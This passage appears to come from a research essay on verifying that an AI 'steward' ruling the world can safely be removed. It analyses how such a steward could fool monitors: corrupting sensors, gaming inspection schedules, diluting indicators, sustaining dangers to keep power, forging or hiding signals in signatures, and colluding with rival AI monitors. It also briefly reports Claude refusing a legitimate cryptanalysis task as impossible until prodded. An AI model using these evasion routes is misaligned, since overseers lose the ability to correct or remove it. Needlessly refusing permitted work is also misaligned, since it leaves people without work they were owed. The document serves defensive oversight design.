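A single accurate instrument that the steward cannot tamper with is enough to expose a false number, but not to prove the true one. The tripwire then needs a rule for what happens when sensors disagree. If any disagreement ends stewardship, a rival government could end it by corrupting one sensor, but if stewardship continues until the sensors agree, the steward can stay in power the same way.

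Noisy sensors make conflicts harder to recognise, because small disagreements between them are normal. Mishra and colleagues handle this by looking for a group of sensors whose readings stay consistent with one another over a long period. In a simulation with five sensors, two of them corrupted, they tested all ten groups of three, and only the group with no corrupted sensors passed.

An attacker can still avoid detection by keeping the false readings close to the true ones. This introduces only a small error into the estimate, but small errors matter near a threshold. Outside estimates of a data centre's power can easily be wrong by a fifth, so a steward might understate its own compute by a tenth without obviously contradicting them. A steward with 32 per cent of the world's compute could then report a share below the 30 per cent limit in the steward tripwire.

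*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (Liu, 2025) shows that people can sometimes recover a system's true state even when more than half its sensors are corrupted. The method computes the state many times, each time ignoring a different set of sensors that has one more member than the number corrupted, and checks whether any answer recurs. In one example, an attacker has corrupted four of six sensors, so ignoring five at a time gives six answers. The two accurate sensors give the same answer and the four corrupted ones give four different answers, so the repeated answer must be the true one.

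This does not contradict the earlier theorem, which covers the worst case. Liu's method requires that the system stay observable after losing any s + 1 of its sensors and that the attacker fail to make enough of the false answers agree. Liu argues that making them agree would be very hard, since the attacker would need to know exactly how people compute each answer and control the right sensors at the right times. But the false signals in the six-sensor example follow preset formulas that are not designed to agree. A steward that ran four of the sensors could presumably coordinate them, and if all four reported 30,000 chips, they would outvote the two accurate sensors.

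All these results assume that people know the maximum number of sensors the attacker could control. If a thousand cameras run the steward's software, all thousand count towards s, and adding another thousand of the same kind doesn't help. Altering the data after it leaves the instruments has the same effect as corrupting the instruments. Digital signatures could reveal such changes, but would not show whether the original measurements were accurate.

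### How Chinese cities under-reported their air pollution

Human officials have falsified data for similar reasons, and researchers have sometimes measured by how much. Until about 2013, local officials in China were responsible for their cities' air quality and also collected the data on it. Their promotion depended partly on meeting targets, and allowing pollution could help the local economy. Their environmental bureaus sent the readings to the central government, which did not validate them.

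Officials could report a number lower than the true one, or they could leave out the most polluted hours. Suppose pollution is at 60 for half the day and 140 for the other half, so the true average is 100. The old rules required only 12 hours of readings for a daily figure, so an official could use the 12 cleanest hours and report 60. The rules later required 20 hours, which would raise the lowest possible figure to 92. A digital signature on each reading would not expose the omission, because every reading would be genuine.

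The central government then automated the monitoring network, so that stations sent their readings to it in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the switch to estimate how much officials had been hiding. It studied PM10, particles no more than 10 micrometres across, at 654 stations. For each station, it used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump at a known date. Automating a city's stations should not have changed the true level of pollution that day, so a jump in the reported level would suggest that the earlier figures were false.

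Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately after automation, and the increase lasted. In the fuller working paper, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), the increase is 35 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with an average of 99.5 after automation. The stations kept the same PM10 instruments and measuring method. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor readings from American consulates in five Chinese cities showed a jump, so the air had not changed. The researchers also found that the stricter rules on missing hours could not alone explain the result.

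The size of the jump varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could analyse individually, 33 had a statistically significant increase, and in 12 the increase exceeded 75 micrograms. Under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. It was also concentrated in PM10, the pollutant that mattered most to officials because it determined a city's score on the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent after automation, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change.

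A steward might falsify the quantity named in the tripwire but neglect related ones. For example, if it under-reported how many chips it had but not how much cooling equipment it bought, the two figures would not match. People might therefore learn more from measurements that have no official role, at least until the steward realised people were using them.

False figures can also have the wrong statistical pattern. The month-to-month variation in reported PM10 grew by about 42 per cent after automation, which suggests the earlier figures had been too smooth. Previous studies had found signs of manipulation around an index value of 100, an important official cut-off. Investigators could similarly check for too many readings just short of a tripwire's threshold. Such tests caught busy human officials, but an AI could easily generate figures with realistic variation.

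Greenstone and colleagues also estimated what the old figures should have been. They trained a neural network on the period after automation to predict PM10 from satellite and weather data, then applied it to the earlier period. The corrected average was 29 per cent higher than the reported one. The method needs a period of trustworthy ground readings. For a steward, that period would probably have to be before it took office, so people would need to start collecting matching data early.

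Automation worked in China because the central government wanted accurate figures and local officials could no longer easily edit them. Local officials might still influence the readings by spraying water near a monitor or through the firms that maintain the stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines those firms' contracts with local governments. An AI steward would be in the central government's position. Connecting every station to the steward's network would prevent local people from falsifying the data but would let the steward edit all of it in one place. The Chinese figures were also compared with data from satellites and foreign consulates, which the officials did not control, and this is the part of the case that could help people check on a steward.

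### Comparing growth figures with night-time lights

Official economic statistics are harder to check than pollution readings, because there is rarely a known date when a government stops editing them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compares countries instead. Places tend to become brighter at night as their economies grow, and satellites record the light. A government can exaggerate its GDP figures much more easily than it can alter a foreign satellite's records.

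Martinez estimates how much reported GDP rises in democracies for a given increase in light, then checks whether it rises by more in autocracies. This method does not assume that light measures GDP accurately. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies, even after Martinez allowed for many other differences between countries. The results suggest that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

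Exaggeration on this scale is hard to notice in any one year, but it accumulates. After 20 years, an economy that had grown by 49 per cent would appear to have grown by 70 per cent. A steward could similarly understate any indicator that adds up over time, such as progress in building defences, by a small amount each year.

The exaggeration depended on incentives, as it did with the Chinese officials. In an earlier version of the study, Martinez (2018) looks at poor countries that qualified for World Bank grants and subsidised loans as long as their national income was below a threshold. Autocracies in this group showed signs of exaggerating their growth only after they crossed the threshold and lost their eligibility. Until then, higher figures could have cost them aid. People should expect similar behaviour from a steward that knows which side of a threshold it prefers.

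Fear of being caught also affected which figures autocracies inflated. In an interview published by the Harris School of Public Policy, *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), Martinez explains that they avoid inflating figures others can verify, such as international trade, which trading partners also record. They mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, for which the government is the only source. A tripwire should therefore use an indicator that at least two parties record separately, as they do with trade. For example, a chip manufacturer's sales records could be compared with the buyer's, provided the steward did not keep both.

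The earlier version of the study also explains why a ruler would bother to falsify statistics that everybody distrusts. As long as the ruler sometimes tells the truth, good news still makes citizens think somewhat better of the ruler's performance. Lying more makes each piece of good news less persuasive, which gives the ruler a reason to limit the lying. A steward that forced every reading to be "not passed" would make the readings worthless, but if it forced only half of them, a "not passed" reading could still lower people's estimate from 50 to 37 per cent.

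Night-time light data also have measurement problems. Regan and colleagues (2025) adjust the satellite record for places too bright for the sensor to measure fully, light that appears to spill into neighbouring areas, and differences between satellites. In several low-income settings, the adjusted data predicted local development better than the unadjusted, particularly over time. Without such adjustments, people could mistake a change of satellite for a change on the ground and wrongly accuse a steward of falsifying figures.

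The 35 per cent figure is also an average across many autocracies, so it does not show that a particular government exaggerated its growth in a particular year. People would need evidence that specific before dismissing a steward. Martinez could use democracies to establish the normal relationship between light and growth, but a world under one steward would have no independently governed countries to compare. People could use data from before the stewardship instead, although new technology might have changed the relationship since then without any tampering.

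Martinez points out in the interview that a catastrophe is hard to hide. Venezuelans could see that their economy was in crisis, whatever the government claimed. People living under a steward could not judge this way whether it was safe to end its rule, because the catastrophe they feared would happen only after the steward had gone.

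## When the steward changes the conditions being measured

Even if the steward cannot tamper with an instrument, it can change the conditions the instrument measures. It could clean up only the places where people take readings. It could change the indicator everywhere without reducing the danger. Or it could maintain the danger, so that a valid indicator keeps correctly showing that people still need a steward. Every reading would be true in these cases, so using a majority of sensors to overrule corrupted ones would not help.

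### Cleaner air near the monitors

The automation that Greenstone and colleagues studied made it hard for local officials in China to edit pollution readings, but officials could still influence the readings by changing the air itself. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* that officials cleaned the air near the monitors.

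The central government judged cities by the average reading of their ground monitors, so the researchers needed a separate measure of the air between monitors. The policy bulletin *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025) uses satellite estimates of fine particles across China from 2008 to 2017. It compares changes in pollution near monitors and farther away as the government automated monitoring in three waves of cities between 2012 and 2014. Before automation, pollution had followed similar trends in both areas. Afterwards, pollution within 3 km of a monitor was 3.2 per cent lower than in unmonitored areas. Across whole cities, the improvement was small and statistically insignificant.

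The researchers found 121 government documents, from 72 cities, that mentioned measures aimed at the areas near monitors, such as limits on coal and traffic. In satellite heat readings, the chance of observing industrial activity within 3 km of a monitor fell by 10.1 per cent relative to unmonitored areas. The gap in pollution was larger in cities that had previously manipulated their data, so some officials seem to have switched from altering the readings to reducing pollution near the monitors.

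American local governments did something similar with time. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and published the schedule in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. Sites that took readings every day had no such gap. When the EPA retired a monitor, the gap closed because pollution rose on the days it would have run.

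The gap was over 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution was above the level of the annual legal standard, and close to zero when it was far below. Cities were also 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. Zou suspects that local governments coordinated the reductions, because factories rarely know last month's readings.

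These effects are modest, but a steward could move its software much faster than a city can clear its air. Suppose the steward tripwire is set at 30 per cent of the world's chips, the steward runs its software on 40 per cent, and inspectors check a tenth of all chips on dates it knows. It could move its software from those chips to others the night before. The inspectors would correctly report finding none of it, and the tripwire would not trigger.

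### How an indicator loses its link to the danger

Inspectors could catch that trick by checking other sites, but they would have a harder time if the steward changed the indicator everywhere. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways this can happen. In the causal form, somebody's intervention changes the relationship between a measure and what it stands for. Their example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills, and builds so many that the windmills slow the wind and the model no longer applies.

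The number of DNA orders that screening flags could lose its link with the danger in two of the ways that Manheim and Garrabrant describe:

| What the steward does | What then determines the indicator |
|---|---|
| Nothing | would-be attackers → dangerous orders → flagged orders |
| Tells companies to flag less | steward → flagged orders |
| Bans all dangerous sequences | steward → dangerous orders → flagged orders |

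In the last two rows, the number of flags depends on the steward and no longer on the number of would-be attackers, which may be the same as before. The steward need not intend this, just as the doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats did not mean to make the heartbeat count useless. Manheim and Garrabrant use the term "adversarial" for cases in which an agent with different goals breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to track.

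A steward could do this to any of the three main candidates for an indicator, either to leave early or to stay.

The first example is compute, with a world stock of 22 million H100-equivalents. The largest rival has 3 million, or 13.6 per cent, and the rival tripwire requires every rival to be below 10 per cent. If a steward that controlled no chips wanted to leave early, it could build 9 million. The rival's share would fall to 9.7 per cent, although it would have as many chips as before, and the steward's own share, 29 per cent, would be just under the limit in the steward tripwire. A steward that wanted to stay could keep a harmless organisation, such as a weather forecaster, at 11 per cent. An absolute threshold would stop dilution from working, but the steward could still give the forecaster enough chips to exceed the threshold.

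Suppose the stewardship ends once companies screen 90 per cent of all DNA made worldwide, and they now screen 80 per cent. The steward could double the world's output by ordering harmless, screened DNA, perhaps to store data, which would raise coverage to 90 per cent without reducing the amount of unscreened DNA. To stay, it could exempt from screening a network of closely guarded laboratories that make 15 per cent of the world's DNA, so that coverage could never exceed 85 per cent.

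People might measure the spread of dangerous capabilities by running laboratory trials of how much public AI models help biologists. A steward in a hurry to leave could order companies to remove biology from their public models. The trials would then show no benefit, but the companies would still have the full versions and could release them soon after the handback. Such trials use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so a steward that wanted to stay could let public models help with the stand-ins while blocking the dangerous tasks themselves. The trials would still show a large benefit.

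### Keeping the danger alive

A steward could also keep its role by making sure the danger never fully ends. Politicians can have the same incentive. Álvaro Uribe won Colombia's presidency in 2002 on a promise to fight left-wing guerrillas, the best known of which were the FARC. Fergusson, Robinson and colleagues argue in *The Need for Enemies* that Uribe's skill at fighting the FARC gave him an advantage over other politicians, which he would have lost by defeating the group.

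In 2008, the Colombian army killed one of the FARC's leaders, news came out that another had died, and soldiers rescued the group's most famous hostage. Each event should have made victory easier, but after each one, the government's military operations fell in municipalities where President Uribe had held televised public meetings, relative to those where he had not. The researchers take these meetings as a sign of where Uribe thought voters were most responsive. They found no such drop when they ran the same test on dates a year earlier. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed Uribe's reasons, but it fits their model's prediction that a leader may try less hard as the goal gets closer.

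Bapat (2011), in *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, finds a similar problem with American military aid. If a government receives aid only while it has terrorists to fight, it has little reason to defeat them. The aid can still keep terrorists out of power. Stewardship could work the same way, with low risk while the steward rules and high risk if it leaves.

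Fergusson and colleagues think that leaders do eliminate a danger when the stakes are high enough, as Winston Churchill did in 1945, shortly before voters removed him from office. The stakes for a steward are even higher, but a steward that can reliably contain a danger doesn't risk a catastrophe by letting it survive, so high stakes may not lead it to eliminate the danger.

The steward could keep people dependent on it without helping any terrorists. It could put its research money into better surveillance and neglect vaccines, or respond to every outbreak so quickly that human health services never got any practice. A tripwire based on human-run drills would then correctly show that people could not cope alone, and keeping the steward would be the right decision at every review. If the steward's effort dropped suddenly as the indicator approached its threshold, that would be a warning sign,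 but a patient steward could work slowly from the start.

### What perfect measurement leaves out

Control engineers have studied attackers who corrupt a system's controls, the devices that change its state, as well as its sensors. An attacker who corrupts the controls can mislead people even when every sensor is accurate. Suppose people count the chips in a data centre every month to work out how many a hidden factory is sending there. If nothing else adds or removes chips, the difference between two counts is the number sent. But if the steward can secretly move chips, a constant count could mean that the factory is idle, or that it sends 1,000 chips a month and the steward removes 1,000.

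*Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) extends the earlier theorem about corrupted sensors to an attacker who has taken over up to s sensors and up to r controls. It proves that people can recover the true state if and only if, after losing any 2s sensors, they could still determine it without knowing what any 2r of the controls were doing. The r is doubled for the same reason as the s.

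The limit of half applies only to sensors. In some systems, people can recover the state even if the attacker has every control. In the factory example, people could install five counters at the data centre and five at the factory gate. If the steward corrupted any two of the ten, people would still know both numbers, however it moved the chips.

Even exact knowledge of present conditions does not reveal the risk after the steward hands back control. If nobody on Earth is making a pathogen, that may be because nobody wants to, or because the steward stops a thousand attempts a year.

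Showkatbakhsh and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the state and the system's rules can work out what the attacker did with the controls. This relies on their assumption that different combinations of control actions never have identical effects. The assumption is harmless if the aim is only to find the state. But a thousand plots and a thousand arrests may leave the world in the same state as no plots and no arrests, and people deciding on a handback need to know which happened.

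If a thermostat works well, people can learn almost nothing about the weather outside from the room's temperature, but they can learn a lot from the heating bill. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple controller like this. The outside disturbance had a correlation of 0.043, indistinguishable from zero, with the quantity that the controller held steady, and a correlation of −0.999 with the controller's own output. By analogy, the steward's effort might provide information that is missing from measurements of the conditions it keeps stable, so people should measure both.

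Engineers can estimate how much a machine has deteriorated even when its controller compensates for the deterioration. In a heat exchanger, which passes heat from one fluid to another, deposits build up and slow the transfer. A controller compensates by making the hot fluid hotter, so the temperature it is meant to maintain barely changes. Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, show in simulations that they can still estimate the loss of heat transfer. They need to know the temperatures of both fluids as they enter and leave, and the equations for heat flow.

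There are no such equations for how many plots an inspector prevents. Anantharaman and colleagues also give a simple example in which the data determine only the product of the controller's strength and the strength of the process it controls. If the product is 12, the two strengths could be 3 and 4, or 2 and 6. In the same way, a strong steward in a dangerous world could look like a weak one in a mild world. A steward could also keep thousands of inspectors busy for show, whereas a thermostat burns only the fuel it needs.

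### When protection and manipulation look the same

A defender of the steward could reasonably object that most of this is its job. People appointed it to stop dangerous DNA orders and break up dangerous collections of chips, and now they treat the results as suspicious. Confiscating unmonitored DNA synthesisers makes an attack harder and also raises the share of DNA that companies screen. The action and the reading are the same whether the steward wanted to protect people or to trigger the tripwire. Even the Chinese officials did some good, since people who lived near monitors breathed cleaner air.

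One response is to design the steward so that it has no reason to influence the indicator. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes this for what it calls "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to specify what we want and easy to do harm by influencing them. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The agent may still affect these things by accident, but it gains nothing by steering them. This might work for an indicator that the steward can leave alone, such as how well human-run health services score in drills, but it can't work for chips or DNA if the steward prevents a catastrophe by controlling them.

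Asking whether a change would survive the steward's departure may be more useful. People could recalculate the indicator without anything that depends on the steward. In the compute example, removing the steward's 9 million chips puts the rival back at 13.6 per cent. In the DNA example, removing the steward's orders returns coverage to 80 per cent. A vaccine factory that people own and run would still count in full, even if the steward had built it to influence the reading. Deterrence is harder to remove from the calculation, since nobody knows how many companies screen their orders only because they fear the steward.

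People could also test for hidden control by disturbing the indicator. In the test Kennaway describes, an experimenter disturbs a quantity that should respond and checks whether something brings it back. If regulators cut the weather forecaster's share of chips to 9 per cent and the share returned to 11 per cent within weeks, something would be keeping it at that level.

The test is better at detecting a steward that wants to stay than one that wants to leave early. A steward that was only protecting people would have no obvious reason to resist a change that made the world look safer, but one that wanted to stay would. Resistance to a change that made the world look more dangerous reveals much less, because both a protective steward and one that wanted to leave early would resist it. A steward that recognised the test could also let the change stand for a while and reverse it later.

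### Making the indicator harder to move

Random checks are the natural way to catch a steward that cleans up only where people look. If it were hiding something at 5 per cent of sites, inspecting 59 sites at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. More frequent checks also help. Zou found that the pollution gap was less than 0.3 per cent, and not statistically significant, at sites that took readings one day in three, although there were signs that officials could still game that schedule. By the EPA's 1993 estimates, daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, roughly twice the $21,000 for monitoring one day in six.

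The steward must not know where the inspectors are going. Zou doubts that even a random schedule would stay hidden from local polluters if officials drew it up at the start of the year. A steward that ran the airlines and telephone networks could probably work out each destination in time to move its software.

The bulletin on China recommends filling the gaps between fixed monitors with satellites, mobile monitors and small, cheap sensors. If people kept some of these sites secret, the steward would have to clean up everywhere to be sure of a good reading. That would solve the problem for air pollution, because people want cleaner air everywhere, but not for a termination tripwire. Secret sites and random checks would not help against the weather forecaster or the extra DNA, because the indicator really would have changed everywhere.

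Another approach is to choose an indicator that is hard to manipulate. Zou found large pollution gaps between monitored and unmonitored days in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These manufacturers run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can easily shift work to another day. Power plants emit more, but many run around the clock, so stopping while a monitor is on would be very expensive.

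Diluting a rival's share of compute would also be expensive. At the same power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's site in Abilene, 9 million H100-equivalents would need about 7.3 GW, nearly half the total for all the sites in Epoch AI's database. People would certainly notice, but the steward could say that the chips were for medical research, and if it had robot factories, it might not mind the expense.

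How hard it is to fake the indicator matters mainly relative to how hard it is to make the world safer. Surprise drills with an unfamiliar virus are a good test if the steward wants to leave early, because the easiest way to get human health services through one may be to make them good at their job. If the steward wants to stay, the drills are a poor test, since it could make the services fail just by hiring away their best staff.

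*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that combining several measures of the same goal could make the result more robust, but its analysis leaves out adversaries.

People could also make each reading matter less. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) argues that a decision-maker should commit in advance to giving such data less weight than they will seem to deserve once they arrive, because this weakens the incentive to manipulate them. A tripwire instead strengthens that incentive near its threshold, where a tiny change in the reading decides whether the steward stays in power. If people took back powers gradually as the indicator improved, the steward would gain less from each small change.

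## Instruments and observers independent of the steward

Outvoting corrupted sensors and making surprise inspections both require some instruments and people that the steward does not control. This is hard to arrange because someone has to build the instrument, house it, transmit its data and analyse them, and the public has to believe the result. A reading is independent of the steward only if the steward controls none of these steps.

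Suppose inspectors install an electricity meter at a data centre to check how much computing goes on there.

| Link | What a steward that controls it could do |
|---|---|
| Building the meter | Put in a chip that under-reports when it receives a hidden signal |
| Housing it | Run a second power cable around it |
| Carrying the data | Change or delete readings on the way |
| Analysing them | Supply software that treats high readings as faults |
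| Believing the result | Convince people that an accurate figure is a mistake |

If each of the five links in a monitoring chain has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, independently of the others, the whole chain is sound only 77 per cent of the time. Three separate chains would all be corrupt at once 1.2 per cent of the time, but 5.6 per cent of the time if they all sent their data through one satellite network. Chips from a single factory could create the same kind of shared weakness, so anyone who buys three brands of meter should check where the chips were made.

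### Sensors on a rival's soil

Arms controllers have worked on this problem for decades. To check that a country isn't testing nuclear weapons underground, other countries want seismometers on its territory, but the host could forge readings that show no explosion. The host also worries that the other countries could use the equipment to spy or falsely report an explosion.

An instrument can protect its readings by attaching to each one a code that it calculates from the reading and a secret key. Anyone who changes a reading without knowing the key will almost certainly get the code wrong. But if foreign monitors know the key, they can forge readings, and the host country can plausibly dismiss real evidence against it as fake.

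*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) presents a solution that Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed over nearly two decades. The solution chains two or more authentication channels, each private to one party. In a simple version, the host, the monitors and a neutral country would each contribute a device with its own secret key, and each device would add a code to every reading.

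Nobody has to keep the data secret, and each party needs to trust only the part it contributed. A forgery would go unnoticed only if all the parties colluded. A party that disliked the evidence could not discredit it by publishing its own key, because the other parties' codes would still protect the data. The parties could also convince an outside arbiter that a reading was genuine.

Several human groups that distrusted one another could protect a meter from a steward in the same way, and the steward would then have to steal or break every key. But if the steward's factories made all the devices, it would in effect hold every key already. Simmons also discovered that digital signatures can carry hidden messages. Ten hidden bits can identify any one of 1,024 sites, so a doctored device could reveal the inspectors' location to the steward while sending accurate readings.

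Simmons assumes that the sensor works and that cheats can only manipulate the data, for example by forging, altering or resending them. If somebody wrapped a seismometer in foam, it would record no tremors, but its data would still pass authentication. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, explains that "authentication" can mean either confidence that the equipment reports accurately or confidence that the data came from that equipment at the right time and that nobody altered them afterwards.

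The International Monitoring System, a worldwide network that detects nuclear tests, needs to authenticate both its data and the commands sent to its stations. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key signatures for data at all critical stations. Anyone can check these signatures without being able to forge them, which suits a treaty with many members. Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, wanted commands to be signed as well. These precautions are worthwhile, since Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) describes how a Greek team interrupted and falsified data from networked seismic sensors.

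Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes locked equipment vaults with switches that report a break-in. Analysts also compare each station's signals with the rest of the network. This is a strong check because a large explosion also shakes the ground in neighbouring countries, where the host country does not control the stations. It would be a weaker check on a steward with authority over the whole planet, because no stations would be outside its control.

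Inspectors can also test the instrument itself. In *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a challenge-and-response test that can check several components at once. Inspectors feed the instrument unusual inputs and compare its responses with those expected from an untampered one. The paper's 2024 preprint notes a trend towards simple hardware that both sides design together and software that is easy to read.

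A steward could build a meter that detects when it is being tested and works normally until the test ends. An old-fashioned meter with a coil, a spinning disc and a dial might be a better defence than testing, because it can't contain a hidden program.

### When AI breaks the codes

Public-key signatures are secure only as long as nobody finds a quick way to solve the mathematical problem behind them. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that experts had been checking for two years. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how a non-specialist researcher worked with the model to find an attack that halved HAWK's effective key strength. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000.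 The attack reduced the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of 67 million.

Nobody was using HAWK in real systems, and the smallest version was only a practice target. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the full-sized versions were still impractical to attack. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day anyway, because making it secure again would have left it uncompetitive. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), a human reached similar results later that week. So the AI's lead over people was short in this case, partly because human researchers had already done most of the groundwork.

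The problem later extended to cryptographic systems in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of these systems, though the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards. Britain's cyber security agency had been briefed, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technical officer as saying that the discovery was new and valid.

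The companies are withholding their methods, which seems sensible while everyone upgrades. But in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms, so outsiders have to work out which codes to trust from hints by people who may not know. Under a steward, treaty monitors could be in this position permanently. The steward would probably be the first to find a flaw, and it could keep quiet for good or bad reasons.

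A broken signature scheme also endangers old records. If a steward learned in its thirtieth year to forge signatures, it could replace the previous 29 years of readings with fakes that passed every signature check. Paper copies held by many different people would reveal the substitution.

People who can meet beforehand can avoid relying on unproven mathematics. Suppose that an inspector and an analyst agree on a prime number p of about 10^18, and that each reading is a number m smaller than p. For every reading, they share two fresh random numbers, a and b, also smaller than p. The inspector sends m together with the code

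t = (a × m + b) mod p,

which is the remainder when a × m + b is divided by p. A steward that intercepts m and t has one equation with two unknowns. Every value of a is still possible, each with its own matching b. For any false reading, all p codes are therefore equally likely to be the right one, and the chance of guessing it is one in 10^18, however powerful the steward's computers are.

The inspector could do the calculation with pencil and paper. Daily readings for 50 years would use about 18,000 pairs of numbers, or some 660,000 digits, which would fit in a book of about 260 pages. The book is the weak point because a hidden camera could photograph it, and anyone who can check the codes can also forge them. Simmons's idea of chaining helps with the second problem, since each group of analysts could give the inspector a different book.

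### Monitors with something to gain

Sound instruments and codes still need people to look after them. After China automated its air-pollution monitors, local officials could still lower a reading by spraying water near a station, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016, the central government put six private firms in charge of the stations. It paid their operating costs itself and assigned each firm cities scattered across several provinces, so that none would get too close to local officials.

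In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, the economists Fisman, Wang and Ye show how some cities got round this. The monitoring firms also sold equipment and services to local governments. Before the reform, a city had a 12.5 per cent chance of signing a contract with a given firm in any quarter, counting only pairs that did business at some point in the study. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm that ran the city's monitors than for other firms. After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution fell by 3.3 to 5 per cent, depending on the measure, but satellite readings showed no significant change.

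The researchers never saw a deal, but the pattern suggests an exchange of favours. The rise in contracts came mainly from cities whose leaders were still young enough to be promoted. Penalties for air pollution also became rarer for factories within 15 km of a monitor, relative to those farther away. About 13 per cent of cities signed these contracts, and Fisman, Wang and Ye estimate that the contracts explain roughly a fifth of one year's fall in reported fine-particle pollution.

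Fisman, Wang and Ye suggest that the government could have restricted contracts between cities and the firms that monitored them, although this might have discouraged firms from bidding. No such rule could fully separate inspectors from a steward that runs the hospitals, farms and power stations. Even if people forbade gifts and paid for inspections from a fund set up before the steward took office, an inspector with a sick child might still wonder how the steward would react to a bad report.

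### Could rival AIs watch the steward?

An AI from another developer could analyse far more data than human inspectors and might understand tricks they would miss. It might also gain from exposing the steward. But a rival that hoped to take the steward's place would have its own reason to report falsely that the danger had passed.

Opposite biases can be useful. Suppose, as in the earlier example of biased readings, that people start with a 50 per cent chance that the danger has passed, and that the steward forces a "not passed" reading half the time. A rival AI has its own instrument and forces a "passed" reading half the time. Each instrument is right 90 per cent of the time when its reading is not forced, and the errors and forced readings are all independent. If both AIs report "passed", the probability that the danger has passed is 94 per cent. The remaining 6 per cent risk is low enough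 to end stewardship if a false release is ten times as bad as a false retention. The steward's "passed" reading alone did not lower the risk enough. If the AIs disagree, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

Collusion mostly makes agreement between the rival and the steward less informative. The table shows what happens if the rival may be secretly working with the steward and repeating its reports.

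| Chance that the rival is colluding | Probability that the danger has passed if both report "passed" | If both report "not passed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 6% |
| 20% | 93% | 20% |
| 100% | 90% | 37% |

When both AIs report "passed", their agreement is still fairly convincing, because this steward wants to stay and never forges that reading. Agreement on "not passed" becomes much weaker evidence, since a colluding pair could report it to keep people under stewardship long after the danger had gone. If both AIs instead wanted to escape human scrutiny, they could agree to report "passed", and agreement on that reading would become the less convincing of the two.

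AIs can also make the same mistakes without colluding. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's outputs. If two honest AIs are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they are wrong in 1.2 per cent of the cases where they agree. If they always make the same errors, they are wrong in 10 per cent, so the second AI provides no extra check.

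The recent work on cryptography is encouraging in one respect, since two competing companies each found weaknesses. A rival might well discover a flaw that the steward hid. But the two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, then coordinated what they would keep secret. They had a good reason, and AIs that wanted to hide a danger from people could have one too.

A monitor may find nothing because it didn't look hard enough. When Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attacks against AES, a widely used cipher, Claude at first refused to try because it thought the task was impossible. After some prodding, it found a faster attack on a weakened version of the cipher. In the HAWK project, one copy of the model dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible and another made it work, so even copies of the same model don't always miss the same things.

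Rival AIs would be more useful as informants than as judges. If one reports 50,000 hidden chips under a particular warehouse, people can go and look. But no single inspection could confirm that there are no hidden chips anywhere, so people would have to take a rival's assurance that the danger has passed largely on trust. Technical findings also vary in how easily people can check them. Anthropic could easily check the HAWK attack by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, which the model had found in a week.

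It is also unclear who would be allowed to build a rival AI to monitor the steward. An AI capable enough to catch the steward may be the kind of system the steward is meant to prevent. People could keep an older model that many of them had studied before the stewardship began, and forbid anyone to change it. This model would be less dangerous, but it would become a worse monitor each time the steward improved.

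### People who can still read the instruments

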